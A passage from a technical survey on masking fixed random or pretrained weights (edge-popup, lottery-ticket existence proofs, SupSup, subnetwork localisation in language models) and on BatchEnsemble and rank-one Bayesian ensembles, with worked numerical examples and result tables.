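| Change in score | +0.30 | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.45 |
| Score after | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Kept after | yes | no | yes | no |

Before the step, the output is 2 − 2 = 0, which is 3 too low, so ∂E/∂y is −3. Each score changes by 0.15 × its weight × its input. Weight 3's score rises above weight 2's, so weight 3 replaces weight 2, the output becomes 2 + 1 = 3, and the error is zero. Weight 4's score rises the most but starts too low for weight 4 to be selected.

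Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such swaps reduce the error on the batch of examples used for that step, provided each swap changes the output only slightly. One weight overtakes another only if its score rises by more, and scores rise for weights that move the output in the direction that lowers the error. The proof does not show that repeated swaps lead to the best mask.

The ImageNet results were much better than Piggyback's results with random weights. The masks in this table keep 30% of the weights. "Constant size" means that all weights in a layer have the same magnitude and random signs.

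| Network | Ordinary training | Mask, normally distributed weights | Mask, weights of constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 61.71% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101 | – | 66.15% | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 67.95% | 73.3% |

The masked Wide ResNet-50 and a trained ResNet-34 both score 73.3%, and the mask keeps slightly fewer weights (20.6 million) than the ResNet-34 has (21.8 million). But the masked network scores 4.8 points lower than the same Wide ResNet-50 with trained weights. Piggyback's earlier mask over a random ResNet-50 scored only 28.5% on ImageNet. That was probably due more to how Piggyback drew the random weights and trained the mask than to any limit on masks themselves.

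Accuracy is worst when k, the percentage of weights kept, is close to 0, which leaves almost no network, or close to 100, which leaves nearly the whole untrained network. It is best when k is between 30 and 70, where there are the most masks to choose from. Wider networks also do better, even with the same number of kept weights, because they have more possible masks.

Edge-popup works on trained weights too. *Ex uno plures* (2021) uses it to split a trained network into an ensemble of subnetworks, with starting scores based on the trained weights instead of random ones.

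### Does a good mask always exist?

For a large enough random network, it does. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, consider every ReLU network with l layers of width d whose layers never lengthen a vector, and inputs of length at most 1. They prove that a random network with 2l layers and width

O(d log(dl / min{ε, δ}))

contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, a subnetwork within ε of any of those target networks. The O means "up to a constant factor". A single random network works for all the targets at once, with a different mask for each.

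The proof replaces each weight of the target with the sum of a subset of random numbers. Suppose the target weight is 0.3 and the random numbers are 0.62, −0.35, 0.19, −0.81 and 0.48. The closest single number is 0.19, which is off by 0.11, but 0.62 − 0.81 + 0.48 = 0.29 is off by only 0.01. Finding a single number within ε of the target takes about 1/ε random draws, while finding a suitable sum takes only about log(1/ε), because n numbers have 2ⁿ subsets. The random network needs twice as many layers as the target because each target weight becomes a group of two-step paths. Positive and negative inputs have separate paths so that ReLU does not block half of the signal.

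An earlier proof by Eran Malach and colleagues needed a width of about d⁵l²/ε², far more than experiments suggested was necessary. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently reduced this to a logarithmic number of neurons per target weight. Pensia and colleagues also showed that their bound is close to the best possible, because some two-layer targets need a random network of width at least proportional to d log(1/ε). Recent papers still cite the 2020 result. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) restates the width as O(d log(dl)), omitting ε and δ, and *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) gives the same logarithmic factor and doubled depth. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) studies the question for attention, the part of a language model that combines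 information from different words.

The original theorem does not specify how many weights the mask keeps. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and Giambartolomei, 2024) addresses this with a nearly tight bound for sums that must use a fixed number of terms.

These results don't show how to find the mask. Choosing the best subset is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof also constructs the mask from the target model's weights, which requires somebody to have that model already. Edge-popup has only training examples. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) reports that edge-popup's average accuracy was noticeably lower than that of ordinary training on every problem tested, including toy problems such as separating points on two circles. The random network in those tests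 may have contained a better mask that edge-popup missed, or it may have been too small to contain one. We can't tell which from the theorem, because it doesn't give the constant factor.

### Choosing the mask by entropy

SupSup, a system by Wortsman and colleagues, keeps a network's random weights fixed and adds one on/off mask, called a supermask, for each task. When the user names a task, SupSup applies that task's mask.

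They also found a simple way for new tasks to benefit from old ones, which Piggyback did not offer. Starting each mask's scores from the average of all earlier masks raised accuracy on twenty tasks made from CIFAR-100 from 89.57% to 91.66%. Separate networks reached 91.62%. (They also tested the system on a hundred ImageNet tasks with the task given.)

When nobody names the task, SupSup looks for the mask that makes the network most confident. It measures confidence by the entropy of the output probabilities,

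H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v,

which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when the answers are about equally likely. Trying all K masks would take K forward passes. Instead, the system blends them, giving mask i a share α_i that starts at 1/K:

p(α) = f(x, W ∘ (α₁M₁ + … + α_K M_K)).

It then computes −∂H/∂α_i for every mask, which is how quickly entropy would fall if that mask's share grew. The "one-shot" version picks the mask with the largest value after a single forward and backward pass. A slower version discards the half of the masks with the lowest values, recomputes the gradient and repeats until one mask is left.

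In a one-layer network with two possible answers and two masks, an image from task 1 might produce raw outputs of (4, 0) under mask 1, a confident choice, and (1, 1) under mask 2, a tie. An equal blend of these outputs is (2.5, 0.5), which converts to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The gradient of entropy is −0.84 for α₁, mask 1's share of the blend, and 0 for α₂, mask 2's share, so the system picks mask 1.

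Now suppose that mask 2 gives (0, 6) on the same image, so it is even more confident, but wrong. The blend becomes (2, 3), and the gradients become +0.79 for α₁ and −1.18 for α₂. The system picks mask 2 and gets the answer wrong. Wortsman and colleagues write that task inference fails when models are "overly confident for the wrong task", and they report limitations on harder and less uniform problems.

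SupSup infers the task very accurately on shuffled digits. After 250 shuffles, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units was 94.91% accurate when choosing the mask from a single image, compared with 96.61% for separately trained networks. Choosing the wrong task counts as an error, so it must have identified the task correctly for at least 94.91% of images. The keyed sum of the same size had fallen to 61.1% by then, even though it did not have to infer the task. A smaller SupSup network learned 2,500 shuffles of ten digits each, giving it 25,000 possible answers, and was still 93.45% accurate, compared with 94.71% for separate networks.

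Shuffled digits are about the easiest case for this method, though. With a mask trained on a different shuffle, the network processes a shuffled digit much like noise, so its output is rarely confident. When the tasks were digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, the system needed the slower version of the method and a batch of 128 images to tell the tasks apart, and it reached 96.13% accuracy.

It also depends heavily on spare outputs that stand for no digit. Training lowers these outputs for every task, and the correct mask lowers them most reliably on its own task's images. After 250 shuffles, the larger network was 95.66% accurate with 200 outputs and 57.03% accurate with 25.

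The system can also use the same gradient to detect new tasks. If no mask stands out, it treats the task as new and creates a mask for it. The smaller network, trained this way with no task labels at any point, was still 92.54% accurate after 2,500 shuffles.

Storing thousands of masks takes space, so the team also tried keeping them in a Hopfield network, a memory of fixed size that stores patterns as stable states. To retrieve a mask, the system starts from the average of all stored masks and adjusts it by gradient descent, over about 30 steps, towards both a stored state and a confident output. The memory needs a number for every pair of mask entries, so it would be too large if the masks covered individual weights. These masks switch whole neurons on and off instead. Average accuracy was 97.43% on five tasks, each of which was to tell two digits apart. Five tasks are too few to show how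 many masks the memory could hold.

### Masks over merged and pretrained language models

Masks can also recover single tasks from models merged by task arithmetic. TALL-masks, a 2024 method, gives each task a mask over the sum of the fine-tuning changes. The mask keeps the merged change to a weight if the task's own contribution is large compared with the other tasks' combined contribution. Suppose task A changed three weights by (0.5, 0.1, −0.4) and the other tasks together changed them by (0.1, −0.6, 0.1). The merged change is (0.6, −0.5, −0.3). Applying task A's mask, (1, 0, 1), gives (0.6, 0, −0.3), which is much closer to A's own change. The method needs no scores or gradients, but it works only to the extent that different tasks make their large changes to different weights.

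With a single pretrained language model, researchers mostly use masks to find where a skill or a piece of knowledge is stored. The weights a mask keeps are sufficient for a skill if the model can still perform it with all other weights set to zero, and necessary if the skill fails without them. A model that stores the same skill twice has two sufficient subnetworks, neither of which is necessary, so removing the weights that a mask isolates may not remove the skill.

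*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) trains masks over frozen language models to find weights that are sufficient to predict each word from the previous word alone. The mask entries can start anywhere between 0 and 1, and a temperature setting that falls by about 0.1% at every step pushes each entry towards 0 or 1. With a starting temperature of 1, an entry with a score of 0.01 is about 0.5 at first and almost exactly 1 after 10,000 steps. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) looks for weights that are necessary for a model to state chosen facts. It tests masks over single weights and over whole neurons, since there was no clear reason to prefer either.

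*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) suggests that skills in ordinary language models overlap heavily. The researchers trained a model on a formal language, an artificial one with strict rules, and found a mask that picked out the weights that handled it. Then they trained the same model on natural language. The subnetwork picked out by the mask still did better at natural language than random subnetworks did, and better than its complement, the model with those weights removed. The researchers conclude that the model was reusing the subnetwork. If so, using this mask to delete the formal language would also damage the natural language. The overlap resembles PackNet's nested tasks, but it was not planned and no list records which weights are shared.

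A mask can also remove too little. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked the neurons in Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by how well they indicated particular language skills. It then used small classifiers to read each skill from groups of 64 neurons. Accuracy fell only gradually from the highest-ranked groups to the lowest, and even the lowest beat the random baseline. A mask that removed the top-ranked neurons would therefore leave plenty of information about the skill in the model. This is weaker evidence than a masking test, because a classifier can read information that the model never uses.

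*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) tests removal directly. For each domain, such as a language or a school subject, it identifies a set of units and sets their activations to zero while the model runs. Zeroing a unit has the same effect as a mask that removes a whole column of the next weight matrix. The test then measures the damage to every domain. For languages, the measure is the rise in negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual text:

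damage to d from masking d′ = NLL_d(units of d′ masked) − NLL_d(random units masked).

Subtracting the effect of a random mask matters because removing any large set of units does some harm. If masking the French units raised the figure for French text by 2.0 and a random mask raised it by 0.5, the damage specific to the French units would be 1.5. Masking the units of a cleanly separable domain would do large damage to that domain and almost none to the others. The paper concludes that domains can be decodable from a model's units without being detachable, and that how modular the parameters are depends on the granularity of the training data.

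## How does BatchEnsemble build members from rank-one scaling?

A mask makes a separate choice for every weight. BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues designed to make ensembles cheaper, uses only one number for each output of a layer and one for each input. Member i has a vector r_i for the outputs and a vector s_i for the inputs, and its weights are

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ).

Matrix multiplication gives the same weights. If diag(r) is the square matrix with r down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

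W_i = diag(r_i) W diag(s_i), so W_i x = r_i ∘ (W(s_i ∘ x)).

A program can therefore run a member without building W_i by scaling the inputs by s_i, multiplying by the shared weights and scaling the outputs by r_i. In the earlier example, with W = [[2, −1], [3, 4]], x = (1, 2), r = (1, 2) and s = (1, 0.5), these steps give (1, 14), the same output as the scaled weights [[2, −0.5], [6, 4]]. In many versions each member also has its own bias, a list of numbers added to the outputs, as *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) describes.

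### The change to W can have full rank

Wen and colleagues call the scaling a "rank-1 perturbation", which makes it easy to think that W_i and W differ by a rank-one matrix. In general they don't. The multiplier r sᵀ has rank one, but the change in the weights is

W_i − W = W ∘ (r sᵀ − 1),

where 1 is a matrix of ones. In the example, the change is [[0, 0.5], [3, 0]]. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so it has rank two, the highest possible for a two-by-two layer.

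Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoMETab*, a method for tabular data, that r sᵀ − 1 has rank at most two. The change to W can still have a high rank, because it is the elementwise product of W and this matrix, and the rank of an elementwise product can be as high as the product of the two ranks. If W has rank 500, the limit is 1,000. By contrast, the low-rank adapters used in language models add a change to W that has low rank by construction.

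High rank doesn't mean much freedom, though. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a member chooses 2,000 numbers, and one of those is redundant because doubling r and halving s gives the same weights. Some things about W can't change at all. Take any two rows and two columns whose weights and scaling factors are all nonzero, and compute

(w₁₁ w₂₂) / (w₁₂ w₂₁).

Each entry of r and s appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. In the example, the ratio is −8/3 for both W and W_i, and it would be the same for any other member. Separately trained networks don't have to share this ratio. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) makes the more general point that the sets of weights BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among those a deep ensemble can reach. The paper also questions whether the trained members differ much in practice.

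Choi and colleagues loosen the constraint by using W ∘ (1 + ABᵀ), where each member has its own thin matrices A and B. When A and B have two or more columns, this form can represent every BatchEnsemble member, as well as members that BatchEnsemble cannot.

### Running every member in one pass

To run several examples at once, a program stacks them as the rows of a matrix X. BatchEnsemble also stacks the scaling vectors. Row n of S holds the input scaling for whichever member handles example n, and row n of R holds that member's output scaling. Writing the formula for each row and stacking the results gives

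Y = ((X ∘ S)Wᵀ) ∘ R.

W is transposed because the examples are now rows. Suppose two members process x = (1, 2). Member 1 has the vectors above, and member 2 has r = (1, −1) and s = (1, −1).

| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| After scaling by s | (1, 1) | (1, −2) |
| After multiplying by W | (1, 7) | (4, −5) |
| After scaling by r | (1, 14) | (4, 5) |

Multiplying by W takes the most computation, and a single operation does it for both rows. A deep ensemble would need a different matrix for each member. Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues note in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) that the same rearrangement works for convolutional and recurrent layers.

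To make a prediction with M members, the program copies the input M times, runs all the copies together and averages the M predictions. Wen and colleagues report that, for an ensemble of four, this was three times as fast as running separate networks and used a third of the memory.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2024), which applies BatchEnsemble to fine-tuning language models, gives the storage for an m-by-n layer with M members as mn + M(m + n), compared with Mmn for separate networks. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and four members, BatchEnsemble stores 1,008,000 numbers instead of 4,000,000.

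BatchEnsemble's speed depends on the hardware. Running four members takes about as many multiplications as running four separate networks, because each member adds its own row to the multiplication. BatchEnsemble is faster because a graphics processor often has spare capacity and can process four rows in little more time than one. *TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) explains that this saving is more likely when the original network leaves the hardware underused. A large model that already keeps the processor busy would gain much less.

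Someone who wants only one member can multiply its vectors into W once and save the result as an ordinary network, which runs with no overhead.

### Signs and zeros

If every entry of r is 1 and every entry of s is 1 or −1, then W_i = W diag(s), and s is a sign key. Parameter superposition fixes such keys in advance and assigns each one to a separate task, whereas BatchEnsemble usually trains the scaling vectors together with W, and all its members work on the same task.

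A zero in s removes a column of the weight matrix, so the member ignores the corresponding input. A zero in r removes a row, so the corresponding output is zero apart from any bias. If both vectors contain only zeros and ones, r sᵀ is a binary mask that switches whole units on and off. Training can make a zero in r nonzero again, because the gradient for that entry depends on the output before scaling, which W still produces.

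In a ReLU network without biases or normalization, a negative entry in r makes a unit active on inputs where its output was previously zero. The next layer's s could not do this, but it could replace any positive entry in r, because doubling an output is equivalent to doubling the matching input of the next layer. Dusenberry and colleagues compared scaling factors of either sign with factors restricted to positive values. Accuracy on ordinary test images was similar, but the unrestricted factors gave better estimates of uncertainty.

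### Training the members together

For each example n, let g_n be the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's scaled outputs. The gradient for the shared weights is

Σ_n (r_n ∘ g_n)(s_n ∘ x_n)ᵀ.

Every member's examples contribute to this sum, but each example changes only its own member's r and s. If two members would move a weight in opposite directions, their contributions partly cancel, so W becomes a compromise among all the members. BatchEnsemble papers call W the "slow weights" and r sᵀ the "fast weights". These names can mislead, because some implementations give the fast weights a lower learning rate than the slow ones, according to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024).

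Members that start with the same vectors and see the same data stay identical. Wen and colleagues set each entry of r and s to 1 or −1 at random, and found that this made the members different enough without adding a term to the error to push them apart. The other common choice is to draw the entries from a normal distribution centred on 1.

These choices give very different starting points. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the weights of two members with random signs are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.001. With normally distributed entries of standard deviation σ, the expected cosine is close to 1/(1 + σ²)², or about 0.98 for σ = 0.1 and 0.64 for σ = 0.5. Only random signs make the members' vectors roughly perpendicular, although Dusenberry and colleagues write that both choices do. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025)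 compares all three starting points and describes the choice as important for performance.

Random signs work badly when W comes from a trained model. Flipping half of the inputs at random makes the expected signal zero, as a random wrong key does in parameter superposition, and the network has to relearn most of what it had learned. Scaling factors centred on 1 leave the expected output of each layer unchanged. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for measuring uncertainty, uses such factors. It starts W from a trained model and gives ten members normally distributed vectors, with σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet. The drawback is that the members start out much more alike than they would with random signs.

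For tables of data, a mixture of the two may work best. Gorishniy and colleagues built ensembles of 32 simple networks and tested them on 46 datasets. The first layer's input scaling was critical. Removing it made the results worse, while removing all the other scaling vectors made them slightly better. Their best version kept all the scaling vectors but initialized every one except the first layer's input scaling to 1, so members initially scaled the input differently but processed it the same way afterwards.

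They also found that BatchEnsemble did better than 32 networks trained side by side with no shared weights. Sharing seems to have reduced overfitting, a common problem on small tables. But too many members could lower performance, perhaps because only a limited number can usefully share one network. The more flexible scaling from Choi and colleagues had an average rank of 2.1 across 37 datasets, where 1 is best, compared with 2.3 for TabM. They don't treat this small difference as evidence that their method is better, so the extra freedom in the multiplier seems to have added little accuracy.

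**Dividing the data.** Networks train on small batches of examples. Wen and colleagues used batches of 128 and split each one among four members, so every member got 32 examples. A smaller share would have caused trouble for batch normalization, a standard step that rescales activations using their average and spread within the batch. (*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* gives each member its own normalization layers.)

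Splitting the batch among members reduces the computation per step but gives each member less data. To compensate, BatchEnsemble trains for 375 passes through the dataset instead of 250. Each member still sees only as many examples as it would in about 94 full passes, although the shared W is updated on every example. BatchEnsemble reports that making the batch four times as large gives the same performance without longer training, but each step then needs four times as many multiplications and four times as much memory for activations.

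Repeating the same examples for every member can exceed the available memory. Dusenberry and colleagues kept the total number of rows fixed as they added members, which left fewer distinct examples in each batch. Results improved from one member to eight but got worse at sixteen, and they suspect the decline came from having too few distinct examples per batch. Giving members different examples may not matter much in itself, since Gorishniy and colleagues found that using the same batch for all 32 members lowered performance only slightly on average.

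An ensemble can be trained to reduce either the error of its average prediction or the average error of its members. Suppose one member gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. When training reduces the error of the average prediction, the gradient weights the first member's error by 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 and the second's by 0.36, so the member that most needs to improve has less influence. When training reduces the members' average error, both weights are 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Dusenberry and colleagues got similar training results from both methods, but reducing the members' average error gave better test results, both for the ensemble and for its individual members.

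### What the 2020 experiments found

The main test by Wen and colleagues used ResNet-32, an image network, with four times the usual number of filters. They compared BatchEnsemble with a single network, four separate networks of the same size, and four shallower networks that together used slightly more memory than BatchEnsemble. They also tested a dropout ensemble, which averages the outputs of several passes through one network, each with different random units switched off.

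The table includes calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, so lower is better. If a model is 90% confident about a group of images and gets 80% of them right, the gap for that group is 10 points.

| | Single | Dropout ensemble | BatchEnsemble, 4 members | Four shallow networks | Four full networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 95.31% | 95.72% | 95.94% | 95.59% | 96.30% |
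| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 78.32% | 78.89% | 80.32% | 79.09% | 81.02% |
| CIFAR-10 calibration error | 3.27 | 2.89 | 2.37 | – | 2.32 |
| CIFAR-100 calibration error | 9.28 | 8.99 | 8.89 | – | 6.82 |

BatchEnsemble achieved about 64% of the full ensemble's gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. It used about 10% more parameters than a single network, while the full ensemble used 300% more. Its calibration nearly matched the full ensemble's on CIFAR-10 but barely improved on the single network's on CIFAR-100. Longer training may explain part of the gain over the single network, but it can't explain the lead over the dropout ensemble, since both trained for 375 passes.

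The benefit was larger when training data was scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, a single network scored 69.37%, BatchEnsemble 76.75% and four separate networks 76.77%. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on so little data leaves the weights close to their starting values, so the members keep their initial differences.

The BatchEnsemble paper also used four members in the attention layers of a translation model with 213 million parameters. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct next word, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 for English to German and from 2.76 to 2.74 for English to French. The English–German model reached its target perplexity about 1.5 times as fast as a single model, but its BLEU score, which measures how closely the finished translations match human ones, was no better.

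Later results with larger image networks were mixed. Dusenberry and colleagues, including Wen and Tran, found that BatchEnsemble raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 76.5% but increased its calibration error from 3.9 to 5.3 points. Their CIFAR-100 results also weaken the claim that BatchEnsemble is the best use of a fixed amount of memory. Four separate half-width networks, with almost the same total number of parameters, matched its accuracy of 81.5% and had about half its calibration error. The small networks in the earlier comparison were shallower instead of narrower, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

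### One pair of vectors for each task

To learn tasks in sequence, Wen and colleagues train W, r₁ and s₁ on the first task. They then freeze W and train only r_t, s_t and a new output layer for each later task t. If all the tasks are available at the start, the method can instead train W on all of them together.

The largest test in BatchEnsemble divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 100 tasks of ten classes each. A plain ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and the version with all 100 tasks had about 30 million, so each task added roughly 50,000, or 0.2% of the plain network. BatchEnsemble consistently beat a network of equal size that retrained only its normalization parameters for each task. Training a separate ResNet-50 for every task served as a rough upper bound.

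On twenty tasks made from CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble's accuracy was comparable to that of progressive neural networks, an earlier method that also prevents forgetting but adds new units for every task and keeps all the old ones. For a small network learning ten CIFAR-100 tasks, progressive neural networks needed 4.16 times the memory of a plain network, while BatchEnsemble needed 1.10 times.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge two limits. A rank-one multiplier may not be expressive enough when tasks differ greatly, and later tasks can reuse only what W learned from the first. Anything learned for task 2 stays in r₂ and s₂, where task 3 can't use it. In the ImageNet test, W learned from only ten classes, yet scaling its features worked for 99 other tasks. But all those tasks involved recognizing objects in photographs from the same collection, so the test doesn't show that W could support a very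 different task, such as reading medical scans. The fixed ratios between weights give a reason to doubt it, because a new task can make existing features stronger, weaker or opposite in sign, but can't freely recombine the inputs of each unit.

### Rank-one Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. It makes a prediction by sampling several sets of weights and averaging the resulting predictions. The usual approach stores a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Such networks also often fit the data poorly.

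Dusenberry and colleagues keep a single value for each entry of W and put distributions only on r and s. For example, an entry of r might have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. On each pass the program draws a value, perhaps 1.07, and uses it as BatchEnsemble would. Training minimizes

prediction error + KL(q(r) ‖ p(r)) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) + a penalty on large entries of W.

Here q is the distribution being learned and p is a distribution chosen in advance, usually centred on 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from p. The first term favours values that fit the data, and the KL terms discourage the network from becoming more certain than the data justifies.

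A rank-one Bayesian network uses several distributions over scalings, usually four, each with its own means and spreads. If every spread shrinks to zero, each distribution becomes a single point and the result is BatchEnsemble. The network is therefore an ensemble whose members each cover a small region of possible scalings.

They tried both normal and Cauchy distributions, the latter of which produce extreme values much more often. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, including accuracy on images damaged by noise, blur and other corruptions. Negative log-likelihood is lower when the model gives more probability to the right answers.

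| Method | Parameters | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 36.5M | 79.8% | 0.875 | 8.5 | 51.3% |
| BatchEnsemble | 36.6M | 81.5% | 0.734 | 3.3 | 54.1% |
| Rank-one Bayesian, normal | 36.6M | 81.3% | 0.692 | 1.8 | 53.8% |
| Rank-one Bayesian, Cauchy | 36.6M | 82.4% | 0.689 | 1.2 | 57.8% |
| Four half-width networks | 36.7M | 81.5% | 0.694 | 1.7 | 53.7% |
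| Four full networks | 146M | 82.7% | 0.666 | 2.1 | 54.1% |

With normal distributions, the method improves on BatchEnsemble mainly in its uncertainty estimates, and the half-width networks do about as well. The Cauchy version is clearly better, especially on corrupted images, but the comparison isn't quite even. The Cauchy version drew four samples from each of its four distributions, so it averaged sixteen passes per prediction, while BatchEnsemble averaged four.

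On ImageNet, the version with normal distributions scored 77.3%, BatchEnsemble scored 76.5% and separate networks scored 77.5%. The normal version had the lowest calibration error of the three. The Cauchy version had no advantage there, and it was worse than the normal version at ranking patients by risk in a test that used hospital records to predict whether they would die. Dusenberry and colleagues suspect that extreme samples make training unstable in deep networks and in recurrent ones, which process long sequences.

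They also suggest why it helps to make each member a distribution instead of a single point. When members are single points, training can move several of them into the same low-error region, where they compute nearly the same function. One distribution can cover that region by itself, so the other members can end up in different regions.

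## Are BatchEnsemble's members really different models?

Averaging the members of an ensemble helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the right answer is 4, one member predicts 3 and another predicts 7. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Their average prediction is 5, which has a squared error of only 1. The improvement of 4 equals the mean squared distance of the two predictions from their average. In general,

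error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members.

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* calls the last term the ambiguity and gives a similar formula for classifiers. If all of BatchEnsemble's members predict the same thing, the ambiguity is zero, and the ensemble makes the same predictions as a single member but takes more compute to run.

For classifiers, researchers often measure disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

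JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_i H(p_i),

where p_i holds member i's probabilities, p̄ is their average over M members, and H is entropy. If two members both give two answers equal probability, the average has the same entropy as each member and the JSD is zero. If one member is certain of the first answer and the other is certain of the second, the average is again 50:50, but neither member has any entropy of its own. The JSD is then log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two members. The ensemble as a whole is equally unsure in both cases, but the members disagree only in the second.

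### A test with four members

In January 2026, a team at TU Wien published *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the most direct challenge to BatchEnsemble so far. The team trained ResNet-18 image networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 passes through the data, with four members in each ensemble and five random seeds. They tested the networks on ordinary images, heavily corrupted images and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

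| | Single network | Dropout ensemble | BatchEnsemble | Four separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Calibration error, ordinary images | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| JSD, ordinary images | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 55.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| JSD, corrupted images | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| JSD, house numbers | – | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |

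BatchEnsemble's accuracy was within the margin of error of the single network's, and its members disagreed about one-eighteenth as much as separate networks did. The house numbers are the most worrying case, because an ensemble's predictions should be uncertain there. BatchEnsemble also saved little training time here. Every member was trained on every image, so training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for four separate networks and 15 for one. It did save memory, with 11.2 million parameters instead of the four networks' 44.7 million.

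In a convolutional network, BatchEnsemble scales whole channels, which might limit how much members can differ. A variant that also scaled the entries inside each filter raised the JSD on ordinary images to 0.010, but accuracy fell to 93.1%. The team then removed convolution and trained four members of a small, fully connected network on handwritten digits. The members gave almost identical answers on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, and the cosine similarity between their weights was close to 1.

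The scaling factors in these tests started from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives an expected cosine of about 0.64 between two members' weights in a wide layer. Training therefore seems to have made the members more similar, as Dusenberry and colleagues suspected it could.

### Few reachable weights, but not necessarely similar ones

The TU Wien team also proves that the combinations of weights BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among those that separate networks can reach. Take one layer in two members, with scaling vectors r and s for the first and u and v for the second. Divide the first member's weights A by the second's weights B, entry by entry. If no entry is zero, the shared weights cancel:

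A_ij / B_ij = (r_i / u_i)(s_j / v_j).

Each ratio between two members' weights is one number for the row times one for the column, so the matrix of ratios always has rank one. For example, the two members of the small layer used earlier have the weights [[2, −0.5], [6, 4]] and [[2, 1], [−3, 4]]. Dividing the first by the second, entry by entry, gives [[1, −0.5], [−2, 1]], where the second row is −2 times the first.

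Separately trained weights almost never satisfy this condition. In a ratio matrix Q of rank one, any two rows and two columns must satisfy Q₁₁Q₂₂ = Q₁₂Q₂₁. Three of these entries therefore determine the fourth, and a number drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling that exact value. Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. Four members of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs depend on at most 1,008,000 numbers, so they can match almost none of the possible settings of the 4,000,000 weights in four separate layers.

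The rank-one condition confines the members to a set of measure zero, but they may still behave differently. A line has measure zero in a plane, yet its points can be arbitrarily far apart. BatchEnsemble members with random signs start almost perpendicular to one another while satisfying the rank-one condition exactly. Masks over one fixed set of random weights also reach only a tiny set of weight combinations, yet Wortsman and colleagues used them to learn 2,500 different tasks. BatchEnsemble itself handled 100 ImageNet tasks when each had its own scaling vectors and output layer.

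Training does less to make the members of an ordinary ensemble differ. They all learn from the same examples with the same correct answers, and training does not reward them for making different mistakes. The members' similarity in the TU Wien tests may therefore come more from the training than from a lack of capacity.

### Scaling that cancels in a ReLU network

Members can also have different weights and still compute the same answers. Consider one hidden unit whose value before scaling is z. BatchEnsemble multiplies z by an output factor r, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by the next layer's input factor, t. If r is positive, it does not change the sign of z, so ReLU lets it through:

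t × ReLU(rz) = (tr) × ReLU(z).

Only the product tr matters. In a three-layer network that is 1,000 units wide throughout, each member has 6,000 scaling factors, but at most 4,000 have independent effects: 1,000 for the inputs, 1,000 for each of the two hidden layers and 1,000 for the outputs.

Most normally distributed initializations fall into this case. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 2% of the factors are negative at the start, and with 0.1 practically none are. Some of the random variation between members therefore cancels out.

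If r is negative, its size still merges with t, but its sign does not. With random signs, any two members have opposite output signs on about half of their hidden units, so those units start out responding to different inputs. To change sign gradually, a factor has to pass through zero, where the unit stops responding to its inputs, so many of the starting signs probably don't change during training.

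Biases complicate this. With a bias b and positive r,

ReLU(rz + b) = r × ReLU(z + b/r),

so changing r also moves the point at which the unit switches on. If all members share b, r is no longer redundant. If every member has its own bias, the bias can make up for the change and the redundancy returns.

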